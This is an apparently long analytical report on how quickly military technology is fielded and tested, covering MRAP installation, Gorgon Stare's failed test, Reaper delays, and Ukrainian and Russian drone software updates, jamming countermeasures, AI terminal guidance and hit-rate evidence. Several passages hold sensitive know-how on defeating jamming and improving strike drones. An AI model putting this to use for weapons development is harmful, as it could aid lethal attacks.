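A jammer protects a vehicle by transmitting on the radio frequencies a bomber might use to set off a bomb. The crew's radio antennas may be a few feet away, so the jammer can in principle drown out friendly calls as well as the bomber's signal.

The MRAP program's trucks arrived from the factories without radios, navigation screens or devices for defeating bombs, so a Navy center in Charleston, South Carolina, installed this equipment. Because the trucks came from several makers and went to several services, the workers ended up with 27 main layouts. They had to test the placement of equipment and antennas to make sure the devices did not interfere with each other.

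Checking for interference in Charleston was far better than leaving it to a crew on a road in Iraq, and it did not slow the program for long. The first ten trucks took an average of 14 days each. By March 2008 the center was handling 276 trucks a week, with less than two days of installation work on each. GAO's two accounts of the program show that engineers knew about the risk and tested for it, but neither reports how often the tests found interference or whether any crews lost their radios in the field.

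### Gorgon Stare

The MRAP makers started from trucks that worked, while Gorgon Stare started from commanders' wish to watch a whole town at once, day and night. An ordinary drone camera shows a single narrow view, and Angel Fire, an earlier system, had failed to give troops in Iraq a picture at night. Gorgon Stare put five daylight cameras and four infrared cameras in a pod under a Reaper, the Air Force's large armed drone, with a second pod to process the images. The Air Force expected one aircraft to supply up to 50 video feeds. An Air Force general told the Washington Post that "we can see everything".

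A rapid-development office called Big Safari ran the program, and Sierra Nevada Corporation built the system. The program cost more than $450 million, and the testers later noted that it had no formal requirements.

The Air Force's 53rd Wing began testing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in October 2010, shortly before the system was due in Afghanistan. After seven flights totaling 64 hours, the testers called the imagery unusable. They paused on November 11 while engineers changed the software and the pod. According to FlightGlobal, the test eventually reached 20 flights and 234 hours. In their draft report of December 30, the testers still judged the system "not operationally effective" and "not operationally suitable", and recommended against fielding it.

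Winslow Wheeler, a defense budget specialist and frequent critic of the Pentagon, obtained the draft and released it in January 2011. He summarized it in *Gorgon Stare Blinks A Lot; Testers Say Don't Field Til Fixed*. The testers had found 13 deficiencies in the most serious category. The cameras could follow vehicles but not people on foot during the day, and could barely follow vehicles at night. Where the separate pictures failed to join up, a large black triangle moved across the image, and the video sometimes dropped out for several minutes.

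Two of the faults were especially a problem for a system meant to find targets. Pictures reached one type of ground station 12 to 18 seconds late, long enough for a car going 40 miles an hour to travel 700 to 1,050 feet. An unpredictable software error also produced a faulty map grid, so the system could report the wrong location for something it had correctly seen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed drone spy system fails testing, according to draft report*, the system was available only 64 percent of the time, and the testers considered its upkeep "prohibitive".

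Its defenders made three different arguments. David Deptula, a retired general who had run Air Force intelligence and surveillance until the previous August, told FlightGlobal that the testers had relied mainly on data from the early part of the trial and that many of the problems were procedural. If he was right, the testers gave little weight to the later flights, which made up most of the hours in the air. But procedural problems also count in an operational test, because the crews in Afghanistan would have to use the same procedures.

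According to Wheeler, Big Safari complained that the testers had gone beyond the specification, saying it had designed the system for flatter ground with more vehicles. This may be a fair defense of the engineers, but it does not help a commander in Afghanistan who has to use the camera over mountains.

Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had a stronger argument. His spokesman said he favored fielding the system as soon as practicable and adjusting it once it was in use. Even a poor wide view might be worth having if engineers could improve it quickly, but only if the troops knew about the faults in the meantime and the aircraft were not needed elsewhere. Reapers were scarce, and Wheeler argued that the new cameras gave field users a worse picture than the existing ones.

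The Air Force had planned to send Gorgon Stare to Afghanistan in late 2010. In early January 2011 it still expected to do so within two months, but promised not to field the system until the theater commander accepted it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *All Eyes on Gorgon Stare*, an Air Force spokesman said that a January revision of the memo reflected several fixes already in place. That does not establish that testers had flown the repaired system and found that it worked. Still, the test had by then led to one round of repairs and given the commander a specific list of faults to ask about.

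### What the hurry cost later

The MRAP program had planned for a small number of trucks with a short life, and the original contracts provided one company technician for every ten vehicles. When the fleet grew past 15,000 and the expected life reached 15 years, the Pentagon had to start handing the work to military mechanics, who had to maintain designs from five makers, with many parts that were not interchangeable. In 2010, Breaking Defense's reporter met mechanics at Bagram Air Field who had lost a special nut from the oil pan of a new MRAP. With no spares available, the truck sat idle for weeks until a replacement came.

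GAO noted that developing and building a weapon usually accounts for only about 28 percent of its lifetime cost. By mid-2008 the Pentagon put development and production of the trucks at up to $29 billion. At that ratio, their lifetime cost would be around $100 billion, although the Pentagon could avoid much of this by storing or retiring trucks early. Nobody had a reliable estimate, partly because there was little data on how often the main parts failed. Emergency appropriations also kept the program out of the services' long-term budgets, which made it easy to put off planning for these costs.

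Urgent wartime requests also took engineers' time away from finishing the Reaper's original design. In 2009, testers rated the aircraft effective and suitable for strikes after its initial operational test. They did not assess its other main job, hunting for targets, mainly because its radar was not ready, and the Air Force deferred 14 required capabilities to later testing. The wars then brought urgent requests for more sensors and features, along with pressure to build more aircraft.

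The Department of Defense's DOT&E found in its fiscal 2011 assessment, *MQ-9 Reaper Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*, that these additions had disrupted the drone's development, testing and fielding schedule. The Air Force postponed the production decision on an improved model from June 2011 to possibly as late as fiscal 2013. The follow-on operational test slipped from 2013 to 2014. The Air Force abandoned plans to field one software version and delayed another. The program had no current, approved test plan, although DOT&E had approved one for the initial test in 2007.

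DOT&E also found that the Reaper remained effective in combat and praised how quickly it had taken on new sensors. A commander in Afghanistan could reasonably prefer a sensor he had asked for last month to a feature that planners had specified years before. But the choice left crews without some planned equipment. Without a working radar, the Reaper could not find and attack targets through cloud. A trial of a 500-pound satellite-guided bomb began in November 2009 but stopped in 2010 because of software faults affecting the bomb's fuze and the conditions in which the drone could release it. The trial was still on hold at the end of fiscal 2011.

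## How drone software is revised from week to week in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone crews cannot wait as long for a software fix as the testers of the Reaper's satellite-guided bomb did, because Russian forces keep changing how they jam radio signals. A drone that reached its targets in April may lose contact with its pilot in June. Soldiers, engineers and small companies revise the drones while the fighting goes on, and one of Ukraine's leading drone makers claims that the country's firms do this every week. Technicians do make some changes that quickly, but most of the changes that outsiders can date took between two weeks and more than a year.

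### From a lost drone to a repaired one

An FPV drone usually depends on two radio links. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other carries the camera picture back. Jamming works best when the drone is closer to the jammer than to the pilot.

The pilot is the first to notice when a jammer hits the video link, because the screen fills with static, or "snow". A Ukrainian engineer explained in Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war*, a series of dispatches from the front, that the Russians are trying to blind the pilot rather than take over the drone.

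A crew that finds a fault has to tell someone who can fix it, often in person. *From repair to innovation*, an article on the Ukrainian site Texty, describes a pilot with the call sign Smoke who comes back from a three-day mission and goes straight to his unit's workshop to help with a video fault. Crews and technicians also share information in closed group chats on Discord, Signal and Telegram. Some companies talk to soldiers at the front over FaceTime, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове стават все по-автономни*, a Bulgarian account of a Business Insider story.

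In a well-equipped unit, technicians who serve alongside the pilots diagnose problems with the drones. In *Speed and Risk* (2026), Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler describe visiting an elite strike unit's workshop in January 2026. Its "fighting technicians" assemble drones, adapt the firmware (the software built into a drone's radio and flight controller) and tell private developers what the crews need.

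Technicians can fix some faults by changing a drone's frequency or loading different firmware, but if the radio cannot reach a clear frequency, they have to fit a new radio. To protect the video link, some units add a device that moves the signal to between 10 and 12 gigahertz, where it is hard to pick out among satellite signals. Others fly a second drone as a relay, which degrades the picture but spares the crew's ground station from the strongest jamming.

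Finally, the technicians test the drone, add the explosives and return it to a crew. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* reports that the whole process takes "weeks", but doesn't give times for the individual steps. It adds that some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive.

Before 2024, Russian troops brought down large numbers of FPV drones by jamming the pilot's commands, either from trenches or with portable sets. The best-known software fix came from small Ukrainian teams that adapted the free civilian programs ExpressLRS, which runs the radio link, and Betaflight, which controls the drone in flight. The military versions, MILELRS and MILBETA, added encryption, frequency switching and backup receivers, and technicians could load them onto the cheap civilian parts that units already used.

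When the new firmware spread in spring 2024, Ukrainian drones stopped falling out of the sky, but within months the Russians switched to jamming the video link instead. Later versions show pilots live measurements of interference, which help them avoid a jammer or track it down. The Russians have since recovered the firmware and are trying to use it themselves.

### How often the software changes

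The claim that Ukrainian firms revise their products weekly comes from Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the drone maker TAF Industries, who said European firms need three to five years to certify even minor upgrades. He was replying to Armin Papperger, head of the German arms company Rheinmetall, who in March 2026 had dismissed Ukraine's drone industry as housewives with 3D printers. Yakovenko knows his own factory, but he was defending it in a public quarrel and did not say what counts as a revision.

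Schwennesen and colleagues give a very different average of six months. Like the other figure, theirs is one executive's statement rather than a measurement. It comes from the director of a sea drone manufacturer, who was speaking in March 2025.

Other estimates are in months. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops lay out what defense companies get wrong—and right* (2026) reports that soldiers at a Kyiv technology fair that spring gave companies three to four months to make a product work. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) describes weapons being tested in combat and modified "within months". Maria Berlinska, who runs the Victory Drones training project, said in September 2026 that technology at the front can change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

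A Russian volunteer group left a better record of software changes, because its releases are numbered and dated. *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, a Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences article by a Swedish master sergeant, traces the group's version of ExpressLRS from release 5.2 in August 2024 to its tenth version almost a year later. The group issued updates monthly, and sometimes every two weeks. It also seemed to know which version worked best on each part of the front, which suggests that pilots were sending regular reports.

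However, frequent releases do not necessarily mean a short update cycle, the time from a fault appearing to a fix reaching users. A team can publish new firmware every fortnight and still need six months to solve one difficult problem. Yakovenko and the sea-drone director could therefore both be right about their own companies.

Hardware changes take longer. Frontline Robotics spent eight months developing version 3.0 of its Linza drone, which can keep working when Russian jamming blocks GPS. The United States delivered more than 500 Puma reconnaissance drones in 2023, and jamming grounded all of them. A Ukrainian company has now fitted them with a radio that lets operators choose a clear frequency band, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine revives its grounded fleet of 500+ US-made Puma drones*.

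| Change | Time | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a drone already in a unit | Sometimes just before use | Visits by Schwennesen and colleagues |
| Releasing new firmware | Two weeks to a month | Russian group's updates, 2024–25 |
| Developing a drone that can work without GPS | Eight months | Frontline Robotics |
| Replacing the Puma's radio | Up to three years | Delivery in 2023, refit by 2026 |
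| Making terminal guidance reliable on small drones | Unfinished after almost two years | A Ukrainian maker, May 2025 |

The Puma figure starts from delivery, so the delay after jamming first grounded the aircraft was shorter.

### Why guidance software takes longer

Terminal guidance should make jamming near the target less effective. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software stores its image and steers toward it. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) quotes a maker who had tested such drones for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". It had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognize a target 500 meters away.

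The software also cannot help until the pilot has brought the drone close enough to choose a target, so improving its target recognition would not solve jamming earlier in the flight. The head of another Ukrainian company complained in 2024 that the Russians were placing jammers along the front line, not just beside likely targets, so crews struggled to keep contact with a drone from the moment they launched it.

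Both armies adopted a simpler solution, a drone that unwinds a fiber-optic cable behind it and needs no radio. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these now make up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cable solved a problem software developers had worked on for years, though it ties the drone to a spool and takes up space on board.

### A day at the test range

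Developers have kept working on guidance. The Fourth Law, a company in Kyiv, flies its terminal-guidance drone every day, and NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes one of these sessions in a field outside the capital. An employee drove a car along a dirt road while a pilot steered the drone, which carried no explosive, toward it and selected the car on a monitor. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car.

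The company says its software can control the last 500 meters of a flight. A small onboard computer recognizes vehicles, tanks and flying objects using a neural network trained on hours of combat footage. The head of the test team, whose call sign is Stab, stressed that a human selects the target.

Daily flights are a good way to catch a software change that breaks something. If yesterday's version followed the car and today's does not, the team knows to check the latest changes. But the company's own staff carry out this developmental testing, and the demonstration involved one car in the open. Such tests give little idea of how an exhausted infantryman would do with the same drone against a camouflaged truck under heavy jamming. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the drone, so their crews find that out in combat.

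### What the state checks before it buys

A Ukrainian drone maker needs the Defense Ministry to "codify" its drone, or officially approve it for military use. The ministry began accepting much less evidence in October 2023, when it introduced a simplified procedure for drones and jammers. According to Radio Svoboda's *Міноборони повідомило про спрощення допуску до експлуатації БПЛА та засобів РЕБ*, officials could approve a model after joint trials or after studying the maker's performance figures. The General Staff would set technical requirements for each type. Previously the procedure had no deadlines, and approval and delivery could take months.

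The government loosened the rules again in March 2026, when it let makers apply for approval regardless of what the army was currently planning to buy. It later dropped the requirement for a notice from the General Staff that the military wants a maker's particular drone, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has simplified the regulations governing drones, electronic warfare equipment, and explosives*. The ministry has ten working days to approve a drone based on the maker's documents.

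Officials must still verify a drone's specifications and test results. For jammers that have not gone through joint trials, the maker must submit its test program, methods and factory test report, and is responsible for the accuracy of the paperwork. Ten working days leave the ministry little time to fly a drone itself, so the army can apparently order a model that no independent tester has flown under jamming. American law would prohibit this for a major weapon but not for a $400 drone.

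Ukraine's defense ministry approved 650 new drone models between January and late September 2026, according to LB.ua's *З початку 2026 року Міноборони кодифікувало 650 нових БпАК* (2026). They included 238 strike copters and 231 drones controlled by fiber-optic cable. That is about 17 models a week, and a full operational test of each would need more ranges, jammers and trained crews than an army at war could spare.

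A drone may no longer match its approved version by the time it flies. Schwennesen and colleagues found that units often use systems before formal review is complete, or modify them afterward in ways that change how they behave.

### How units and makers find each other

The Ukrainian state buys most of its drones from more than 500 competing companies. The 2023 rules allowed any state buyer to purchase a drone after joint trials with its maker. Brave1, the government's defense technology cluster, brings developers and soldiers together and runs Brave1 Market, an online marketplace where units can choose their own equipment. The government also awards units points for hits confirmed on video, and units can exchange these points for more drones.

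These arrangements give manufacturers a reason to act on a unit's feedback, because a unit that chooses its own drones can stop ordering a model that keeps losing its signal. If a central office chose the drones, the unit could only complain. A company commander in Ukraine's 38th Marine Brigade said some manufacturers had adjusted their drones to suit his unit, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Guerrilla Drone Warfare Is Spurring a US Military Shift*.

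Points are less certain to help improve the software. The government uses points to see which units are hitting targets and to send more drones to crews that use them well. But crews earn points for hits, and nothing comparable for working out why a drone missed.

### Delta and the use of combat footage

Crews and commanders also share information through Delta, a battle-management system that combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio traffic on one digital map. Aerorosvidka, a volunteer group, began developing it after Russian-backed forces started fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The army resisted it for years and adopted it widely only after the 2022 invasion.

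*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), describes the software in use in a bunker on the eastern front. An officer enters the position of a Russian soldier, and a marker appears on every nearby unit's map. When the first drone misses, the officer sends the location and a video of the attack to two other drone teams.

Delta also stores the history of targets. An officer who clicked on a Russian howitzer could see when it was first spotted, which Ukrainian units had attacked it and how often. The next crew can then avoid repeating a tactic that has already failed. American commanders had less information about Angel Fire, when no database recorded whether equipment worked. However, engineers need to know not only which attacks failed but also which radio and firmware each drone was using.

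Developers also use the footage to train software that spots targets. They show a recognition model large numbers of images in which people have marked the vehicles, until it can pick out vehicles in new images. Ukraine has trained such tools on millions of hours of drone video. One of them, Avengers, works with Delta's video service to find targets and pass them to strike units.

Image-recognition models must be continually retrained on new combat data to cope with the enemy's new camouflage and decoys, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukraine also shares its data with foreign companies. After meeting the head of the American software company Palantir in May 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, said that partners could train their models on real data from a modern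 war while Ukraine got new systems faster (quoted in The Insider's *General AI*, 2026).

### Russia's two drone factories

The Russian drone Ukrainians know best is the Geran-2, Russia's version of Iran's Shahed-136. It carries a warhead hundreds of miles to a fixed target. Because Ukrainian analysts collect the wreckage, outsiders can follow changes to the drone month by month, as CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* does.

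Two factories build the drone. Alabuga, in Tatarstan, began by assembling Iranian parts. Kupol, in Izhevsk, started production in 2023 and soon used Chinese engines and a Russian satellite receiver. Drones from Izhevsk tend to be better made, while Alabuga improvises more. The factories sometimes solve the same problem in different ways. When Russia began painting its drones black for night attacks in November 2023, Izhevsk painted the whole aircraft, while Alabuga at first painted only the underside. It is unclear how much the factories compete or cooperate.

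Russia's most frequent changes to its Geran drone were to the antenna that receives satellite navigation signals. The antenna has several small elements that together can cancel out interference from particular directions. It can resist one fewer source of jamming than it has elements, so four elements can resist three sources and eight can resist seven. The Geran had four elements in 2023. A circular eight-element antenna was in use by January 2025, a 16-element version by March, and a different 16-element layout about three months later. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reports that the Ukrainian analyst Serhii Beskrestnov expected 20 elements in September 2026.

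The first change in this quick series may have been slow. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May. A document that appears to be a Russian technical report blamed the rise on a faulty eight-element antenna, made by placing two four-element units side by side, and recommended arranging the elements in a circle. If the report was right, the repair came about eight months after interceptions peaked. But the Geran may never have carried the faulty antenna.

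Another change took even longer. In November 2023 a Geran from Alabuga crashed with a mobile phone modem taped to its tail fin in a 3D-printed box. Until then, the drones had sent nothing back to Russia, so their operators did not know whether they had arrived. Ukrainian analysts believed that the modem reported the drone's position over a Ukrainian phone network. If the reports stopped early, the Russians could guess that air defenses were nearby and send the next drone around them. Russia had a standard version of the device by early 2025, and by June almost all Gerans carried one. Russia also tried a Starlink satellite terminal in September 2024 but did not pursue it.

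CSIS describes the whole revision cycle as taking weeks. Its most striking evidence is a Russian Geran drone that Ukrainian forces shot down on October 15, 2025, with a receiver that workers had installed on October 8. That week shows how fast a finished drone gets from the factory to the launch site. The design changes took longer, at two to three months for antennas and more than a year for the modem. Rapid delivery still matters, because a fix made on the production line can be in use within days.

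Russian engineers eventually could no longer improve the Geran just by swapping parts. A jet engine doubled its top speed, but the Iranian airframe was too weak for the stress of flying that fast. The engineers had to design new airframes, which appeared in 2026.

Russia has been slower to adopt good ideas for small drones. In 2023 Aleksandr Barashkov, a developer at Gagaring Laboratories, saw the need for encrypted control links and later produced one called Kuznechik. Procurement officials initially derided it, and the army kept buying drones with poorly configured civilian radios, which Ukrainian operators learned to disarm in flight. Dmitry Rogozin, who heads a Russian brigade that develops new technology, has called for linking front-line needs directly to engineers and production, according to The Strategist.

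### Where the loop breaks

An update can make a drone more dangerous for its own crew. The Russian volunteers who modified ExpressLRS disabled the command that shuts off a drone's motors, so that Ukrainian operators could not fake it while the drone was in the air. But the drone's own pilots then could not stop the motors once they had armed it, and some users were injured. A few trials with ordinary crews might have exposed the problem.

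The number of versions also creates work. The Swedish master sergeant counted at least 25 builds of Russian drone software, about four of which received regular updates in 2025. Ukraine's Defense Ministry said in August 2026 that units were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision. Each new radio option gives a crew another way around jamming, but someone at the front has to configure it and make it work with everything else. A fix written for one drone may not work on the model the neighboring battalion flies.

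Access to fixes is uneven. Units reach developers through informal contacts, often relatives, so a brigade has an advantage if one of its soldiers is related to a software engineer. Researchers and reporters tend to visit units with good workshops. Other units wait months for equipment that is already outdated when it arrives, according to Just Security. The title of LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025) suggests that some soldiers spend their own money to make state-supplied drones usable.

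Crews may also misjudge what went wrong. Static on the screen could come from Russian jamming, a loose antenna or a jammer switched on by a friendly unit nearby. Schwennesen and colleagues watched operators cope with failing systems and often struggle to explain the faults. Two years earlier, operators had told them that 3D-printed replacement parts failed at significant rates. If a crew blames the enemy for a cracked part, an engineer may spend weeks reworking the radio while the factory keeps using the same plastic. Makers may be tempted to blame soldiers instead. Taras Chmut, who heads the military charity Return Alive, complained of companies that do this when a drone does not work, in dev.ua's *This user provides you with a reservation*.

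A central record of faults might settle some of these disputes. The Defense Ministry announced an online service called Feedback to collect soldiers' comments for drone makers, according to dev.ua's *Development is currently underway*. LB.ua's *Як виробники і військові шукають рішення для якісного та швидкого зворотного звязку* (2026) reports that in July 2026 units and makers were still looking for a fast and reliable way to exchange information.

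Production is the hardest part to speed up. Yakovenko says that TAF alone makes up to 100,000 FPV drones a month. If the company takes a month to put a fix into production, it could build that many more with the fault, and technicians would have to correct them one at a time or fly them as they are. State deliveries add to the delay. Serhiy Sternenko, a volunteer and prominent critic of the state's drone purchases, said in September 2025 that drones bought by the state take one to six months to arrive, and that the General Staff chooses models without much interest in their characteristics. His estimate may be too pessimistic, but even a two-month delivery is as long as the shortest gap between new antennas for the Geran. Berlinska wants Ukrainian engineers to forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead, which would give factories time to prepare.

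## How well rapidly fielded drones have worked in Ukraine

Ukrainian officials, drone makers, soldiers and outside researchers have given hit rates for drones ranging from about 10 percent to 80 percent. The figures differ partly because different people did the counting. Officials and makers have reason to exaggerate because they want funding and orders. Drone teams can count their own flights accurately, but only on their own stretch of the front. Outside researchers have less reason to exaggerate, but they may be repeating figures from officials or makers.

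### How a forecast became a claim

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent. The official called jamming the main problem and predicted that drones operated by AI could hit about 80 percent of their targets. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported the story later that year, when only a small part of Ukraine's fleet used AI software.

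The 80 percent figure was therefore a forecast, but within months people were quoting it as an actual result. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, a March 2025 CSIS study found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to as much as 80 percent. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the same study as finding a "three- or four-fold" improvement. The two descriptions match only if the drones started near 20 percent, since going from 10 to 80 percent would be an eightfold gain.

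The size of the improvement depends on the starting hit rate. The official had given 10 percent as the rate for new pilots in 2024, and a unit that already hits 40 percent of its targets would only double its rate by reaching 80 percent.

Makers also claimed 80 percent in 2025. The commander of Typhoon, a National Guard drone unit, described mixed results when his unit tried the technology, according to a Forbes report summarized by Euromaidan Press. In its headline, Euromaidan Press called human pilots superior.

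### One team's own count

The most detailed public count comes from a user with nothing to sell. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and kept statistics. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports that 43 percent of the team's flights hit the intended target and exploded. His figures account for most of the rest:

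| What happened | Flights out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The drone hit the target and exploded | 43 |
| Russian jamming brought it down | 31 |
| It hit the target but did not explode | About 10 |
| Another drone interfered with its signal | At least 3 |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down without warning | About 3 |
| Other causes, including crashes, misses and dead batteries | About 10 |

The last row is simply what remains, assuming that the other categories don't overlap.

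The 43 percent success rate leaves out missions that the team turned down because of weather, technical trouble or jamming. Including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 percent, which means the team must have turned down between 43 and 115 missions for every 100 it flew. About a quarter of its drones had a fault that kept them from taking off, usually in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. A software update sometimes fixed the fault, but often the team could only strip the drone for parts.

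Operational testers would count most of those problems against the drone's suitability, because the troops could not keep it ready to fly. The FPV was also less effective than its hit rate suggests, because most of the team's targets had already been hit by a mortar or by a munition dropped from a reusable drone. Fewer than one mission in ten ended in a precision strike that no other weapon could have made.

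Jajcay's numbers cover one team in one of the hardest sectors, and he does not give the total number of flights. His unit had no drones guided by fiber-optic cable, which are immune to jamming. But his 43 percent figure is well within the official range from 2024, and because he was disillusioned with the drones, he is unlikely to have inflated it.

Other evidence suggests that hit rates did not improve much on their own. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government's Brave1 technology cluster, said the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing, according to Euromaidan Press. He was arguing for more drone autonomy, so he had a reason to stress the decline.

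Drones can cause most casualties even with a modest hit rate. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) attributes 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the front-line zone to drones. In *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council claimed in January 2026 that FPV drones alone caused 60 percent of Russian losses. Much of this toll comes from the number of drones used. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, published by the Australian Army's research center, puts Ukraine's monthly use at about 10,000 in 2024 and more than 200,000 in 2025.

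### What terminal guidance does in flight

After the pilot has selected a target and the drone has locked on, the onboard computer looks for the same shape in each new camera image and adjusts the motors to keep flying toward it. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and does not understand the situation as an operator would. According to CSIS, many makers sell this guidance system as a separate module that fits different types of drone. The module is a small chip with its own software and sometimes its own camera.

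The drone no longer needs its radio link at that point, so losing the signal behind a hill or a tall building matters as little as being jammed. Jajcay's pilots often lost contact when they descended toward a target, because the ground blocked the signal. They would fly the drone higher, point it at the target and hope that its momentum carried it there, which had almost no chance of working for a target as small as a doorway. A computer that keeps steering after the signal is lost should hit such targets much more often.

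AI guidance can also extend a drone's reach. A pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike 20 kilometers away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he told Reuters (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). One successful strike does not establish a hit rate, and people in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needs improvement.

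Guidance software cannot help a drone that jamming stops early in its flight, that never takes off or whose explosive fails. Jajcay's figures give a rough idea of how much these other failures matter. If his team had lost no drones to Russian jamming, and the drones saved had succeeded as often as the others, 62 percent of its flights would have succeeded, the same rate as among the flights that were not jammed (43 of 69). To reach 80 percent, the team would also have needed better fuses and software that prevented many of the crashes and misses.

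Terminal guidance also introduces new failures. The computer can lose its lock when the target passes behind trees or smoke, or turns so that its outline changes. If the radio link has gone by then, the pilot cannot correct the error. Some software tries to find the target again, but it may be unable to distinguish between two trucks of the same model in a convoy and could lock onto the wrong one.

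The system Mex described may have this problem. It has a memory of motorcycles, cars and other objects, and if he marks a point away from a car, it shifts its aim to the car. This helps a pilot with a shaky hand, but if a civilian's car is parked near a military one, it might send the drone to the wrong vehicle.

Camouflage may be the biggest obstacle at the front. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times, "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets, not more," because Russian troops still camouflage them. He was probably talking about how often the software picks out a target, rather than how often the drone hits it. A human pilot may still see a tank under a net and steer the drone into it, but in fully automatic attacks the hit rate could not exceed the share of targets the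 software finds.

Matviyuk is a maker and gave no data, but his remark runs against his commercial interest, so it deserves more weight than a maker's claim of 80 percent. The remark and the claim may also describe different targets. He said that automatic targeting works well in large offensives where targets are in the open, and a developer's test range probably resembles those conditions more than it resembles a Russian trench line.

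One expert told UNN that a system error on a drone sent to fly 200 kilometers alone could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Horowitz and colleagues describe a related accident in which electronic warfare pushed a Ukrainian naval drone off course and it exploded in a Romanian port. Ukrainian makers and officials say a human always decides to strike, but an error can still occur after that decision, when the pilot may no longer have a link to the drone.

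### The ministry's test

In September 2026 Ukraine's Defense Ministry and Brave1 tested guided drones from seven companies in the first large trial to use a single scenario and fixed criteria. According to the ministry's announcement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometers, find a moving light armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

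This is better evidence than a company's own demonstration, because the buyer set the task and at least one product failed it. It still falls well short of an operational test. The announcement does not mention jamming, camouflage or ordinary soldiers at the controls, and other evidence suggests problems under those conditions.

Three attempts are also too few to measure a drone's true hit rate precisely. A drone that hits 80 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of passing, and one that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance. If all seven drones had a true hit rate of 60 percent, six or more would still pass in nearly a quarter of such trials. The result therefore rules out very poor software but cannot distinguish good software from excellent software, even on a clear range.

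The ministry also said that the number of successful strikes using AI guidance had grown tenfold since January. Units could have achieved this by launching ten times as many guided drones, without any improvement in the software. The increase does suggest that units find the drones useful enough to keep launching them. A separate range trial that spring covered new FPV drones from eight makers, but Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported only that some had "already demonstrated high effectiveness".

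### What a better hit rate is worth

The average number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by the hit rate. Jajcay put the materials for one FPV flight at about $500, which gives the following costs:

| Hit rate | Drones launched per hit, on average | Cost per hit | Drones needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 5 | $2,500 | 11 |
| 40 percent | 2.5 | $1,250 | 5 |
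| 80 percent | 1.25 | $625 | 2 |

The last column assumes that each attempt is independent. If each drone has a 40 percent chance of hitting, the chance that five all miss is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent. At the front, a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the second too, so a crew facing one may need more drones than the table shows.

An upgrade that raises the hit rate from 40 to 80 percent is worth buying as long as it less than doubles the price of the drone. For a unit of beginners who hit 20 percent of the time, a drone with the upgrade could be worth up to four times the price. A higher hit rate also saves time. Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions and sometimes waited half an hour for a free radio frequency, so five attempts in a row could take more than an hour, by which time a vehicle has usually moved.

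The number of drones an army needs per hit also depends on how many fail on the ground. If a quarter never take off, the army must buy almost seven at a 20 percent hit rate and 1.7 at 80 percent. Better quality control at the factory would lower that number at every hit rate, without any AI.

### Interceptors against Shahed drones

Ukraine's interceptor drones are the strongest case for fielding weapons quickly. An interceptor is a fast drone, usually flown by a human pilot, that destroys another drone in the air. When Russia began launching Shahed drones in autumn 2022, Ukraine had few ways to stop them. It relied mainly on heavy machine guns, jamming and, sometimes, expensive missiles, according to the Greek site Newsbeast.

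FPV pilots then found they could occasionally chase down a Russian aircraft. In summer 2024 the charity Come Back Alive started a project called Dronopad ("Dronefall") to help other units repeat these successes. Taras Tymochko, who leads it, said it was unclear at first whether the idea would work widely, and many expected the Russians to defeat it within a month. Interceptor drones became useful against Shaheds once they could exceed 200 kilometers an hour, he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Ukraine's front line became a laboratory for drone innovation*.

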